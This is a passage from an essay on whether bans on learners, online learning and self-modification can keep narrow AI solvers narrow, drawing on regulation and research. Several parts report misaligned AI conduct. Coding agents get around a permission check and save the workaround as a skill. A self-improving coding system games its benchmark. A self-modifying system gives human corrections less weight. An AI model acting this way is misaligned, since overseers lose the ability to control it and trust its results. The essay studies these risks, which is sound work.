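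They removed most of this help for the main experiments, which allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn and ran on 10,000 processes. Each task was to tell apart two classes of small image. Half used pictures of objects from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the other half used handwritten digits. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on class pairs that the search hadn't used. After the researchers tuned the best program's constants, its accuracy on full-size CIFAR-10 images was 84.06%, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression, a simpler linear method. It also beat both on three other image datasets, though its lead over the two-layer network was only 0.4 percentage points on one of them.

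The winning program used different weights in training and testing. It added up the weights from all the training steps, switched to this total at the end of Predict, and restored the ordinary weights at the start of Learn. Learn never ran during testing, so the total stayed in place. This was legitimate and resembles a known technique for improving accuracy, but someone who had watched the program only in training would have been wrong about which weights it used in testing.

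The search also adapted the learners to their training conditions. When the researchers allowed only a few passes through the training data, programs that gradually reduced their learning rate emerged in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 when they allowed more. With very few training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced programs that added random noise to their calculations, a known way to avoid memorising the data. None of the 30 comparison runs, which had ten times as many examples, did so.

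AutoML-Zero's results show that an evolutionary search can find learners, but they don't show that narrow tasks favor them. Its program template includes a function reserved for learning, and the search scores each program on its performance after training. A search with no Learn function, no labelled examples and a task that fixed rules can handle well might never produce a learner, and AutoML-Zero doesn't test that case.

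Hubinger and colleagues give a reason why a search for a narrow solver might not produce a general learner. Most training methods improve a solver by small steps, so they need a path along which nearly every step raises the score. An optimiser may be useless until a large part of it is in place. The objection is weaker for the smallest learners, since AutoML-Zero's reference method for linear regression needs only four instructions in its Learn function. It is also weaker when a language model proposes the code, because language models were trained on many descriptions of learning algorithms and can write a complete one in a single step. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find new learning algorithms for games with hidden information, though the researchers had asked for learning algorithms.

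Searches have since found much more powerful learning rules than AutoML-Zero did. DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, is a rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). To find it, the researchers created a large population of agents, each playing in its own environment, and used one shared neural network to determine how all the agents updated themselves. They adjusted this network to make the agents perform better. One version of the rule, discovered on 57 Atari games, also trained agents successfully in environments not used during discovery. The rule improved as the researchers added more, and more varied, environments.

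DiscoRL searched for an update rule and scored candidates by how well agents learned with them, so the task required a learner. It is strong evidence that search can produce a general learner, but no evidence that search does so by accident. The same applies to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), which presents a search for a rule that adjusts a player's strategy after each match of a repeated game. The rule stays fixed in use while the player's strategy continues to change.

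Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, repeated the DiscoRL procedure at a much smaller scale, using 16 games built from random neural networks rather than designed by people. The resulting rule trained agents better than an untrained rule did on all 26 evaluation games, including six human-designed ones. It did worse than DQN, a standard hand-written learning algorithm, on most of the 26 and on all six human-designed games. This was a single run by an independent researcher, so it can't show how reliable the method is.

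Gaspard's choice of games matters more for the premise. He wanted games in which learning could beat simple patterns of action, so he trained a standard learner twice on each candidate game and kept the game only if both copies clearly beat the best constant action and the best repeating sequence of actions. This removed the games in which a very simple fixed solver would do just as well. A test of whether narrow tasks produce learners would have to include those games, let the designer choose freely between fixed programs and learners, and count how often it returned each.

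### 4. A general learner brings risks that a fixed solver does not

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a designer could accidentally produce an optimiser, and that the optimiser could pursue the wrong objective. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If the agent has learned to seek red things instead of doors, then in a building with blue doors it will skilfully navigate to red objects.

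But freezing the agent doesn't prevent this. An agent that learned nothing after release would still head for the red objects, so a fixed solver can be dangerous. Small learners can also be harmless, as the self-correcting parcel formula is.

A general learner's abilities after release depend on data that nobody had when they tested it. Oh and colleagues report that the DiscoRL rule works in environments with radically different observations and actions from those used to discover it, and in agents with many more parameters. An earlier rule, from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), was discovered only in toy environments but still produced agents that could play Atari games to a non-trivial standard. Testing a rule like this on the tasks it came from therefore reveals little about what it could learn later. Its range does have limits, and *From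 Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) treats as an open question what happens when a rule discovered by solitary agents is used with a teammate that is also adapting. These agents were playing games, so the results are evidence of unexpected range but not of harm.

johnswentworth argues that general components could also make a system safer. General-purpose search takes its goal as an input, so people who could find that input might be able to replace a bad goal with a good one. A large collection of fixed rules, each with part of the goal built into it, has no single place to make that change. This strategy is only a proposal, and it requires people to locate the goal inside a trained system. He also warns that a system's abilities could increase rapidly once it acquires general-purpose search. A company that can't yet find and replace the goal would take that risk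 without the safety benefit.

### 5. Therefore, leave learners out of the search space

Even if all four premises hold, excluding learners lowers the score most on varied or changing tasks. The reason to exclude learners is also strongest on these tasks, because a designer is more likely to return one. On a task like tic-tac-toe, fixed rules are good enough, so excluding learners barely affects the score but also achieves little.

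The best argument for having the ban anyway is that people often don't know which kind of task they have. The courier company might move from one depot to 100 without thinking of it as a change of task. With the ban, the new program predicts badly, and the company has to decide openly whether it wants a learner. Without it, the search may produce a learner before anybody has considered whether they want one. This assumes that the ban works, but a designer may be able to rebuild a learner from permitted parts.

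The company could also reduce the variety in the task and leave the search space alone. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping training tasks highly restricted, for example by building many separate AI services instead of one general system. For the courier, this would mean running 100 searches to give each depot its own fixed formula, and storing 1,000 numbers in total. A designer would then have little reason to prefer a learner, and the fixed formulas may predict just as well. This approach doesn't help when a bridge closes, because the task then changes within a single depot.

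## Forbidding online learning

The simplest way to keep a solver from learning in use is to stop its stored parameters from changing. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices already do something like this, so there is some practical experience with it. But a program can also keep what it has learned outside its parameters, and a company that wants to prevent that needs a stricter ban.

### Three versions of the ban

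The weakest version of the ban only freezes the parameters. The courier company's self-correcting formula violates it because the formula changes its coefficients after each delivery. But suppose the company fixes the coefficients and has the program add the formula's average error over the last 20 parcels to each new prediction. If the formula was accurate until a bridge closure made every delivery four hours longer, the correction reaches two hours after ten late parcels and four hours after twenty. The coefficients never change, so whether the program complies depends on whether the company counts the average as a parameter or as working memory.

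A stricter version also forbids the program from keeping any state between runs. This rule has to define a run. If a run is one parcel, the program cannot keep a running average, but if a run is a day's batch of 500 parcels, it can build up an average in the morning, use it all afternoon and delete it at midnight. The rule also has to keep the freeze on parameters, because a program could otherwise change its weights for one problem and discard the changes before the next run.

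The strictest version also requires that the same input always produce the same output. A program that checks the weather online before each prediction and stores nothing passes the no-memory rule but fails this one. A language model usually fails it too. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, points out that a fixed model that samples its output may respond differently to identical inputs.

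What the same-output rule excludes depends heavily on what counts as the input. The same deliveries in the same order always produce the same coefficients in the self-correcting formula, so the formula is a fixed function of its complete history. The rule excludes it only if the input is the current parcel alone.

If a run is one parcel and the input is its ten measurements, the three versions work out as follows:

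| Program | Frozen parameters | Also no state between runs | Also same output for same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Self-correcting formula | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fixed formula plus average of last 20 errors | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fixed formula plus live weather | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Frozen language model with recent deliveries in its prompt | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

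The language model technically satisfies the no-memory rule because it stores nothing itself. But the company's database stores every delivery and pastes the latest 200 into each prompt, so the model and database together do learn. To prevent this, the company would have to apply the rule to the whole system, including the database.

### Rules that already freeze solvers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the weakest version of this restriction in its guidance. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from 2024, covers models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning and reinforcement learning. EASA also said it would at first accept no machine learning in components at the highest levels of safety criticality. The paper isn't binding, but it gives manufacturers an early view of what EASA is likely to require.

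EASA's first draft of formal rules, NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, keeps the limit. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA states that online learning during operations is "not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers are expected to train models offline and introduce new versions through a documented change process. 120mAGL's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-regulation site, also lists online learning systems among the draft's exclusions. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not yet responded to them.

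It is less clear whether the limit will last. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with nobody present. EASA's (2026) announcement doesn't mention online learning, and neither does EASA's (2026) overview for a conference of aviation directors that September. Adding reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily lift the limit, since a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval.

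The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started closer to the strictest version. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and doesn't change with use. Its examples are lookup tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. Most of the AI medical software the FDA had cleared by then was locked. An adaptive algorithm, in contrast, might adjust to a hospital's patients or one physician's preferences, and the paper notes that adaptation could even change the device's intended use.

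A law passed in 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which allows a manufacturer to make the planned changes without a further application. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) describes what such a plan contains under the FDA's draft guidance. The manufacturer describes each modification, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. The modifications must be specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use. For an adaptive algorithm, the FDA would also consider what limits the plan places on automatic updates.

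The courier company could write a similar plan for its formula. For example, each coefficient might change by at most 5% a week, and only if the new version predicts last month's deliveries at least as well as the old one. The formula could then follow gradual changes in traffic, but a coefficient would need at least 15 weeks to double, which would give people time to notice.

These rules are meant to provide assurance, and neither regulator presents them as a way to stop narrow software from becoming general. In its guidance, EASA asks developers for evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it hasn't seen. If the model keeps changing, that evidence describes a system no longer in use. Ordinary aviation software must meet a stricter standard, DO-178C, under which developers trace requirements to the code and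 back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* notes that this assumes deterministic behaviour, and that a trained model's weights don't follow from any written requirement.

According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, the document leaves out artificial general intelligence because nobody can presently certify it, but allows off-the-shelf language models under strict limits on how critical their role may be. This matters here because a language model with frozen weights can still learn from its prompt. The FDA's requirement that a modified device keep its intended use comes closer to limiting generality, but it governs what the manufacturer offers the device for, and the software might be able to do much more.

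### Learning in a network's state

A network can learn without changing its weights if it can store what it learns elsewhere. A recurrent network can use its state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step based on the old state and the latest input. The weights determine how the state is updated, and they can implement a learning rule such as the least-mean-squares rule. The number that the rule adjusts is then held in the state, while the weights stay fixed.

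The idea that a network can learn while its weights stay fixed goes back at least to Cotter and Conwell's *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn* (1990). In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained a recurrent network on many quadratic functions and then fixed its weights. The network could still learn a new quadratic function from examples.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) extended this to learning by trial and error. It trained a network on randomly drawn tasks, such as bandit problems with ten options, or arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. The network attempted each task repeatedly, and its inputs at each step included its last action and the reward. Between attempts it kept its state, which was cleared before the next task. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights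 to increase the total reward over all the attempts at a task. This favours weights that make the network explore early and exploit what it finds later. After training, the weights stayed fixed, and the network stored everything it learned about a new bandit in its state.

With ten arms and 100 pulls, the network collected about 83 rewards on average, compared with 50 for random choice. This was about as good as the Gittins index, a classical method for balancing exploration and reward. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected about 439 rewards and the index 464. But when the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the index, it did about as well as the index itself. The weakness therefore seems to have been in the training procedure, and a network with fixed weights could do better. In simulated mazes, the network usually found the target faster on its second attempt,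 though it sometimes failed to retain the target's location and had to search again.

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) described much the same method. One test was a bandit task with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms paid $5 and the others paid $1. The eleventh paid at most $1, but the amount identified the $5 arm, so that 20 cents meant arm 2. With its weights fixed, the network pulled the eleventh arm first, then went straight to the $5 arm and stayed there. An ordinary bandit algorithm treats each arm separately, so it would have to find the $5 arm by trying them. The training had produced a learning method that suited these tasks better than a general-purpose one.

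Both groups deliberately rewarded learning. But the ingredients they used are common: a network with memory, feedback on its earlier answers, and training on a family of related tasks. The courier company would use all three if it trained one recurrent network on 100 depots and told it how long each parcel had actually taken. The company might then satisfy EASA's frozen-model condition with a program that still learns at every depot.

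### Learning from the prompt

Large language models are better evidence that such learners can arise without anyone designing them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could do many tasks, such as using a made-up word in a sentence, without any change to its weights. The training objective didn't include learning from examples. But predicting text on every subject is a broad task, so GPT-3 doesn't show that a parcel predictor would acquire the same ability.

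The structure of the data seems to matter as well as its breadth. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) reports that small image-labelling models learned from examples in their input when images of the same kind came in clusters and many kinds were rare. Otherwise, the models tended to memorise the labels in their weights. Delivery records may well have both features, since delays cluster on the same roads and most addresses appear rarely. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports similar experiments in which the ability often faded if training continued for long enough. Developers might therefore be able to remove it from a narrow model by training for longer, though these experiments used small models and artificial data.

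There is a simple case in which we can calculate how a frozen model might learn from its prompt. Suppose the prompt gives two solved examples, where an input of 1 has the answer 1.5 and an input of 2 has the answer 3, and asks for the answer to an input of 4. Gradient descent that starts from a weight of zero, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the weight in one step to

0.1 × (1 × 1.5 + 2 × 3) = 0.75

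and predicts 0.75 × 4 = 3. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines information from different parts of its input through an operation called attention. A simplified form of attention multiplies the new input by each old one, which gives 4 and 8, uses these numbers to weight the old answers, and adds up the results:

0.1 × (4 × 1.5 + 8 × 3) = 3

The prediction is the same, but the model has not stored a new weight. A second layer can have the same effect as a second step, which raises the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

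*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) proved that this simplified attention can carry out a step of gradient descent, and found that small models trained on such problems arrived at much the same solution. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans et al., 2022) found that the predictions of small transformers closely matched those of standard methods for fitting a line, and that which method they matched depended on the depth of the network and the noise in the data.

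Large language models probably don't work the same way. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compares in-context learning with gradient descent in a model trained on ordinary text and finds that they change its outputs differently. Large models may use some other procedure, or several, but which one hardly matters for a ban, because freezing the weights leaves the procedure intact.

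What a model can learn this way depends partly on how much text fits in its prompt. In the technical report *Gemini 1.5* (2024), Google's Gemini Team gave a frozen model reference material on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap et al., 2024) attributes almost all of this kind of improvement to a grammar book's translated example sentences, and very little to its explanations of grammar. In either case, the frozen model acquired a new skill from text it had not been trained on.

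### Learning through written notes

A skill learned from a prompt disappears when the run ends, unless somebody saves the text. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had language models update a file of useful strategies and code after each problem, which they could consult on the next one. Nobody changed the models' weights or told them the correct answers. On the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% after it wrote a short Python program to solve the puzzles and began reusing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition.

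The Game of 24 result is less dramatic than it sounds, because GPT-4o could already write the program and mainly needed a record that it worked. Dietterich might have called this symbol-level learning. But anyone who had tested the model without its notes would have greatly underestimated what it could do with them.

Notes can also make a model worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was 66.7% accurate with 18,282 tokens (pieces of words) of accumulated notes. When it rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes. The paper's method makes small additions and edits instead of rewriting everything. It improved results by an average of 10.6% on tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as operating apps, again without changing the weights.

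A rule against keeping state between runs would forbid both methods, and a company could enforce it by deleting the file. The rule is harder to enforce with an agent that can write to other places. If the parcel program can add comments to customer records and read them the next day, it has a memory, even if the company never set one up. The company would have to control everything the program can both write to and read from.

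### What the bans cost

To measure how much freezing the weights reduces performance, we need to compare the same model with and without weight changes. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, using ARC, a set of puzzles introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

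With so few examples, the researchers had to make their own training data for each puzzle. They used one of the solved pairs as the question and the others as examples, then repeated this with each pair. They also rotated, reflected and recoloured the grids to make many more variations. They trained a small set of extra weights on this data, answered the puzzle, then discarded the extra weights. This is the case mentioned earlier, in which a program changes its parameters but keeps nothing between runs.

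Changing the weights made the fine-tuned model up to six times as accurate. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 53% on ARC's public validation puzzles. The benefit was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The frozen model scored 50.5% with ten examples of each task in the prompt, and training on the same examples raised this to 57.8%. Freezing the weights therefore reduced accuracy greatly on unfamiliar puzzles and moderately on tasks closer to ordinary text.

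Frozen models have since become much better at ARC. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit, and 87.5% with far more computing. The model produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but its weights stay fixed. These scores aren't exactly comparable with the 53%, because o3 faced different puzzles and OpenAI had trained it on some of ARC's public ones. They show that developers could get excellent results on these puzzles under the weakest ban, though changing o3's weights for each puzzle might have raised the scores further. Frozen models have improved since o3.

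Part of the reason is that the frozen model still learns from its prompt. To solve an ARC puzzle, it has to work out an unfamiliar rule from the examples there, which is close to what a ban on learners is supposed to prevent. A company that sees no loss of performance after freezing its solver should therefore check whether the task needs no learning or the solver is still learning in another way.

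The strictest ban removes these other ways, but it greatly reduces performance on some tasks. In the RL² bandits, each arm's chance of giving a reward was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A program that can't remember earlier pulls averages 0.5 per pull on a new bandit, however well it is designed. A player who knew which of the ten arms was best would average 10/11, or about 0.91. The RL² network averaged about 0.83 over 100 pulls, so removing its memory would reduce its reward by about 40%.

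Another example is a customer-service program, which can't tell what "yes" refers to if it sees only the latest message. If the company counts the whole conversation as the input, the program can answer sensibly without breaking the same-output rule. But the customer can then also teach the program something new during the conversation, so the rule no longer excludes in-context learning.

For predicting delivery times, the courier company can probably accept the strictest ban and rely on monthly releases. If it also wants a program that finds the fastest of three routes, it could compromise by allowing a small memory, such as the 100 bytes considered earlier. The route chooser would fit, because a count and an average for each route take 48 bytes. A recurrent network with 256 numbers in its state would need 2,048 bytes, which is over the limit. The limit doesn't cover a language model's prompt,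 however, and if the prompt can be long enough to describe a complicated job, it may also be long enough to teach the model a new one.

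## Forbidding open-ended self-modification

A program with frozen parameters can still change what it does if it can edit its own code. The parcel program, for example, might keep its ten coefficients and add an eleventh input for the weather. To forbid this, people have to decide which parts of the program must stay the same and whether any changes are harmless enough to allow.

### What the ban covers

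*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) divides self-modification into five kinds, or axes, according to what changes. All five could occur in the parcel program.

| What changes | What this includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | How the program corrects itself, including its step size | It doubles its step size |
| Representation | The range of formulas it can express | It adds the square of the distance as an input |
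| Architecture | How information flows between its parts | It sorts parcels into urban and rural and uses a separate formula for each |
| Substrate | The kind of machine and memory it runs on | It starts keeping records on a disk |
| Approval rule | How it chooses and accepts edits | It judges edits on last week's deliveries instead of last year's |

Doubling the step size changes how the program arrives at a formula, but not which formulas it can express. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that switches between update rules is still a single learning algorithm, with the switch as one of its steps. A ban on editing the update rule therefore achieves little if online learning is allowed, because the designer can build the switch into the original program. A change of architecture matters only through the formulas the program can then express, so Wang and colleagues treat architecture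 as a special case of representation.

A program can also change its behaviour without modifying its code. Suppose the parcel program reads its formula from a text file and evaluates it. The program could rewrite the file every night, and an inspector who compared the code in January and June would find no difference. The ban therefore has to cover everything the program executes or interprets, including files that look like data. The program might also start with 100 inputs and give 90 of them, including the weather, a coefficient of zero. It could then begin using the weather by changing a parameter, so a ban on self-modification works poorly without a freeze on parameters.

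### Bounded and open-ended change

Self-modification is bounded if people can set a limit in advance on what the program could become. For example, engineers might write and test eight formulas, and the program might pick one each month. Self-modification is open-ended if there is no such limit, as when the program may replace itself with any Python code that scores better.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, classify changes by how long they last, what they can affect and how much of the process runs without people. They call a change local if the system discards it at the end of the episode, and persistent if it carries over to later work. In recursive development, the system also modifies the procedures that produce, judge or admit later changes. In their example, two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses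 it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for finishing the task and uses it again on later jobs.

Recursive development isn't quite the same as open-ended change. A program that edits its approval rule might still have only eight formulas to choose from, and a program with a fixed approval rule can grow without limit if the rule keeps accepting larger versions. To exclude learners, limiting the possible versions matters more than fixing the approval rule. But the approval rule often enforces that limit, and then the program must not be able to edit it.

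A bounded list can still contain a general learner. If one of the eight options is a frozen language model with a long prompt, the company has approved a general learner in advance. So people need to check the list's contents as well as its length.

### Known algorithms without self-improvement

The known-algorithm non-self-improving (KANSI) strategy, mentioned earlier alongside Drexler's model, includes a ban on extensive self-modification. A KANSI system might get its advantage from sheer scale, for example by running on a very large computing cluster, while people continuously monitored its processes and the problems it was trying to solve.

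Forbidding open-ended self-modification would simplify several safety problems. One is reflective stability, which is whether a system that can rewrite itself will keep its goals and safeguards. Another is ontology identification, which means finding the things people care about within the system's own model of the world. This is easier if the system doesn't keep replacing that model. Dangerous abilities would also be easier to limit, because the system couldn't add to them by editing itself.

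Forbidding self-improvement gives up whatever capability self-improvement would have provided, and nobody knows how much that is. If the gain is large and comes early, a KANSI project might lose to a competitor with no such restriction. This is one of several reasons the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has not confined its attention to KANSI designs.

The KANSI proposal also includes an objection to itself. People can't edit their own brains, but they invented calculators, which let them do arithmetic in a way their brains don't. A system that can't edit itself may likewise build tools to do the thinking it would have preferred to do internally. If the parcel program can write and run scripts, it could write a better predictor, run it on every parcel and pass on the answers. Its own code would be unchanged, but the company would be relying on a predictor that nobody had approved.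 A system has the most reason to do this when the way it thinks is very different from the way it would choose to think. Preventing this might take constant supervision, and even then people could miss some cases.

The strength of the objection depends on what the solver can do. It doesn't apply to a formula made of additions and multiplications, because such a formula can't write a script. But an agent designed to write software builds outside tools as its main task, and a ban on building them would prevent it from doing that task.

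### When a changing program can still learn

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about how much a program can modify itself before it loses a standard guarantee from learning theory. The guarantee holds for a family of formulas if, for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, a program given a large enough sample will, with probability at least 1 − δ, choose a formula whose error is within ε of the best in the family. The guarantee is called distribution-free because it must hold whatever process generates the data.

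The sample size depends on the family's capacity, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way.

In their main example, a program uses polynomials to divide points into two classes. Suppose the courier company only wants to know whether a parcel will be late, and has one measurement x, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The program computes

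w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d x^d

and predicts "late" if the result is positive. With degree d = 1, the prediction can switch only once as x increases. The program can label two parcels in all four possible ways, but it can't label three parcels late, on time and late, in that order. With d = 2 it can. In general, the VC dimension is d + 1.

The program may change its update rule, which doesn't affect the degree d. It may also raise d by one whenever this improves its own measure of success. Each increase keeps all the old polynomials and adds new ones, so the best fit to past deliveries can't get worse. Suppose lateness is as random as a coin toss. If the company has records of 20 parcels with different values of x, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit them all perfectly, but it will still be wrong about half the time on new parcels. As more records arrive, a perfect fit requires a higher degree,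 so the program keeps raising d, and each increase looks like an improvement. Setting a cap on d in advance prevents this.

The theorem covers any program of this kind. It concerns the union of all the families the program could reach under its own rule for accepting edits. The distribution-free guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension. The proof applies the standard theorem about fixed families to the union.

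Limiting each version separately isn't enough. Suppose each version of the program predicts whether a parcel will be late from a wave of fixed frequency, which it can only flip upside down. It can label a single parcel either way, so its VC dimension is 1. But if the program can switch to a version with any other frequency, then for any number n, the versions together can produce every possible labelling of some set of n parcels, so the combined family has an infinite VC dimension.

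Wang and colleagues also offer a way to permit some self-modification. Their two-gate rule accepts an edit only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. On separate validation data, the new version's error is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε allows for chance in the validation data, and τ is the real improvement that people want to guarantee.
2. The new family lies inside a larger reference family with a capacity of at most K, which people chose before seeing the validation data.

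With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the program starts with an error of 30%, the best formula in the reference family has an error of 10%, and τ is two percentage points, there can be at most ten accepted edits.

The rule can be strict enough to reject many useful edits. Up to a constant factor, ε is √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is now the chance that the validation data are misleading. With K = 10, δ = 5% and 10,000 parcels, ε is about 0.036, and an edit would have to reduce the measured error by about nine percentage points. With a million parcels, a reduction of 2.7 points would be enough.

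The guarantee also fails if the program can weaken the gates, so even this fairly permissive scheme needs to protect them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or applying a similar rule to any edit of the gates. They acknowledge that the last option creates a regress and don't claim to have solved it.

The theorem concerns only generalisation, so an agent could satisfy it while reliably extending a harmful skill to new cases. A finite capacity also does not exclude general learners, since even enormous ordinary neural networks have a finite VC dimension if their size is fixed. The theorem also assumes that new data come from the same source as the old data. This assumption fails when a bridge closes, which is when the courier company would most want its program to change.

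In a position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same three researchers connect their result to safety (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They argue that a self-modifying system could keep passing tests while becoming harder to correct. For instance, a system that learns both from success at its task and from human corrections might gradually give the corrections less weight. They support this with theory and a small synthetic study, and don't claim to have shown it in deployed systems. They want a system to keep learning from people, which seems to conflict with the proposal to exclude learners, but a frozen solver doesn't need to learn from corrections if people can replace it.

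### What self-modification adds to performance

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system that writes software, provides the clearest measurement of what we might lose by banning open-ended self-modification. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on coding problems instead.

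The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a frozen language model and Python code that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A separate language model reads the agent's record on the coding tasks and suggests an improvement, and the agent edits its own code to add it. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The researchers ran 80 rounds, with one new agent per round.

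Selection favours agents with high scores and agents with few working descendants. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no working descendants and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no descendants has a weight of 0.047. Weak agents are therefore chosen occasionally, which matters because some of the best agents descended from versions that scored worse than their parents.

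The agents gained better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file. They also began making several attempts at a problem and using a language model to choose the best one. The researchers compared the full system with two reduced versions on SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
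| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from a sample of 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the full system improved the agent from 14.2% to 30.7%.

When the starting agent makes all the edits, it acts as a fixed designer, and the solvers improve without designing anything. On SWE-bench, this produced 19 of the 30 points of improvement, and the other 11 depended on letting improved agents do the editing. A reasonable first estimate is therefore that banning self-modification during design would reduce the improvement by 11 points. This is rough, because each SWE-bench run takes about two weeks and a score based on 200 tasks has a standard error of around 3.5 points. The researchers repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got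 consistent results.

A ban that applied only after release would not have reduced performance here. The agent that scored 50% doesn't rewrite itself while it solves the benchmark's problems, so a company could use it unchanged. The company could also have hired people to design an agent, since this one did about as well on SWE-bench as the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked.

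Allowing self-modification during design undermines the rest of the proposal to restrict the search space. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the designer and the solver are the same program. It can rewrite itself in Python, which can express any learner, so any limit on what it may build has to come from outside the program. The researchers kept some parts out of the agents' reach, including the language model's weights, the archive and the rule for choosing agents. They also ran the system in a sandbox with strict time limits, and report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But the system sometimes gamed the measure it was supposed to improve instead of solving the underlying problem.

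Some of the improvements carried over to other tasks and language models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the starting agent scored 19.0% with the same model. However, the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent with either of two Claude models. The underlying language model was already general, so these results don't show that self-modification made a narrow program general.

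Later systems can change more of themselves. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by combining the part that does tasks and the part that makes edits into one program that can rewrite both, including how it makes later edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this system and an earlier one, Gödel Agent, as fully open-ended and credits them with gains across several domains.

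The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two more self-modifying systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search for agents by scoring whole lineages of them. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, so a ban on self-modification during use would rule it out. Under the same ban, a company could still use the Huxley-Gödel Machine to find an agent and then freeze that agent before using it.

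### Whether safety survives the next edit

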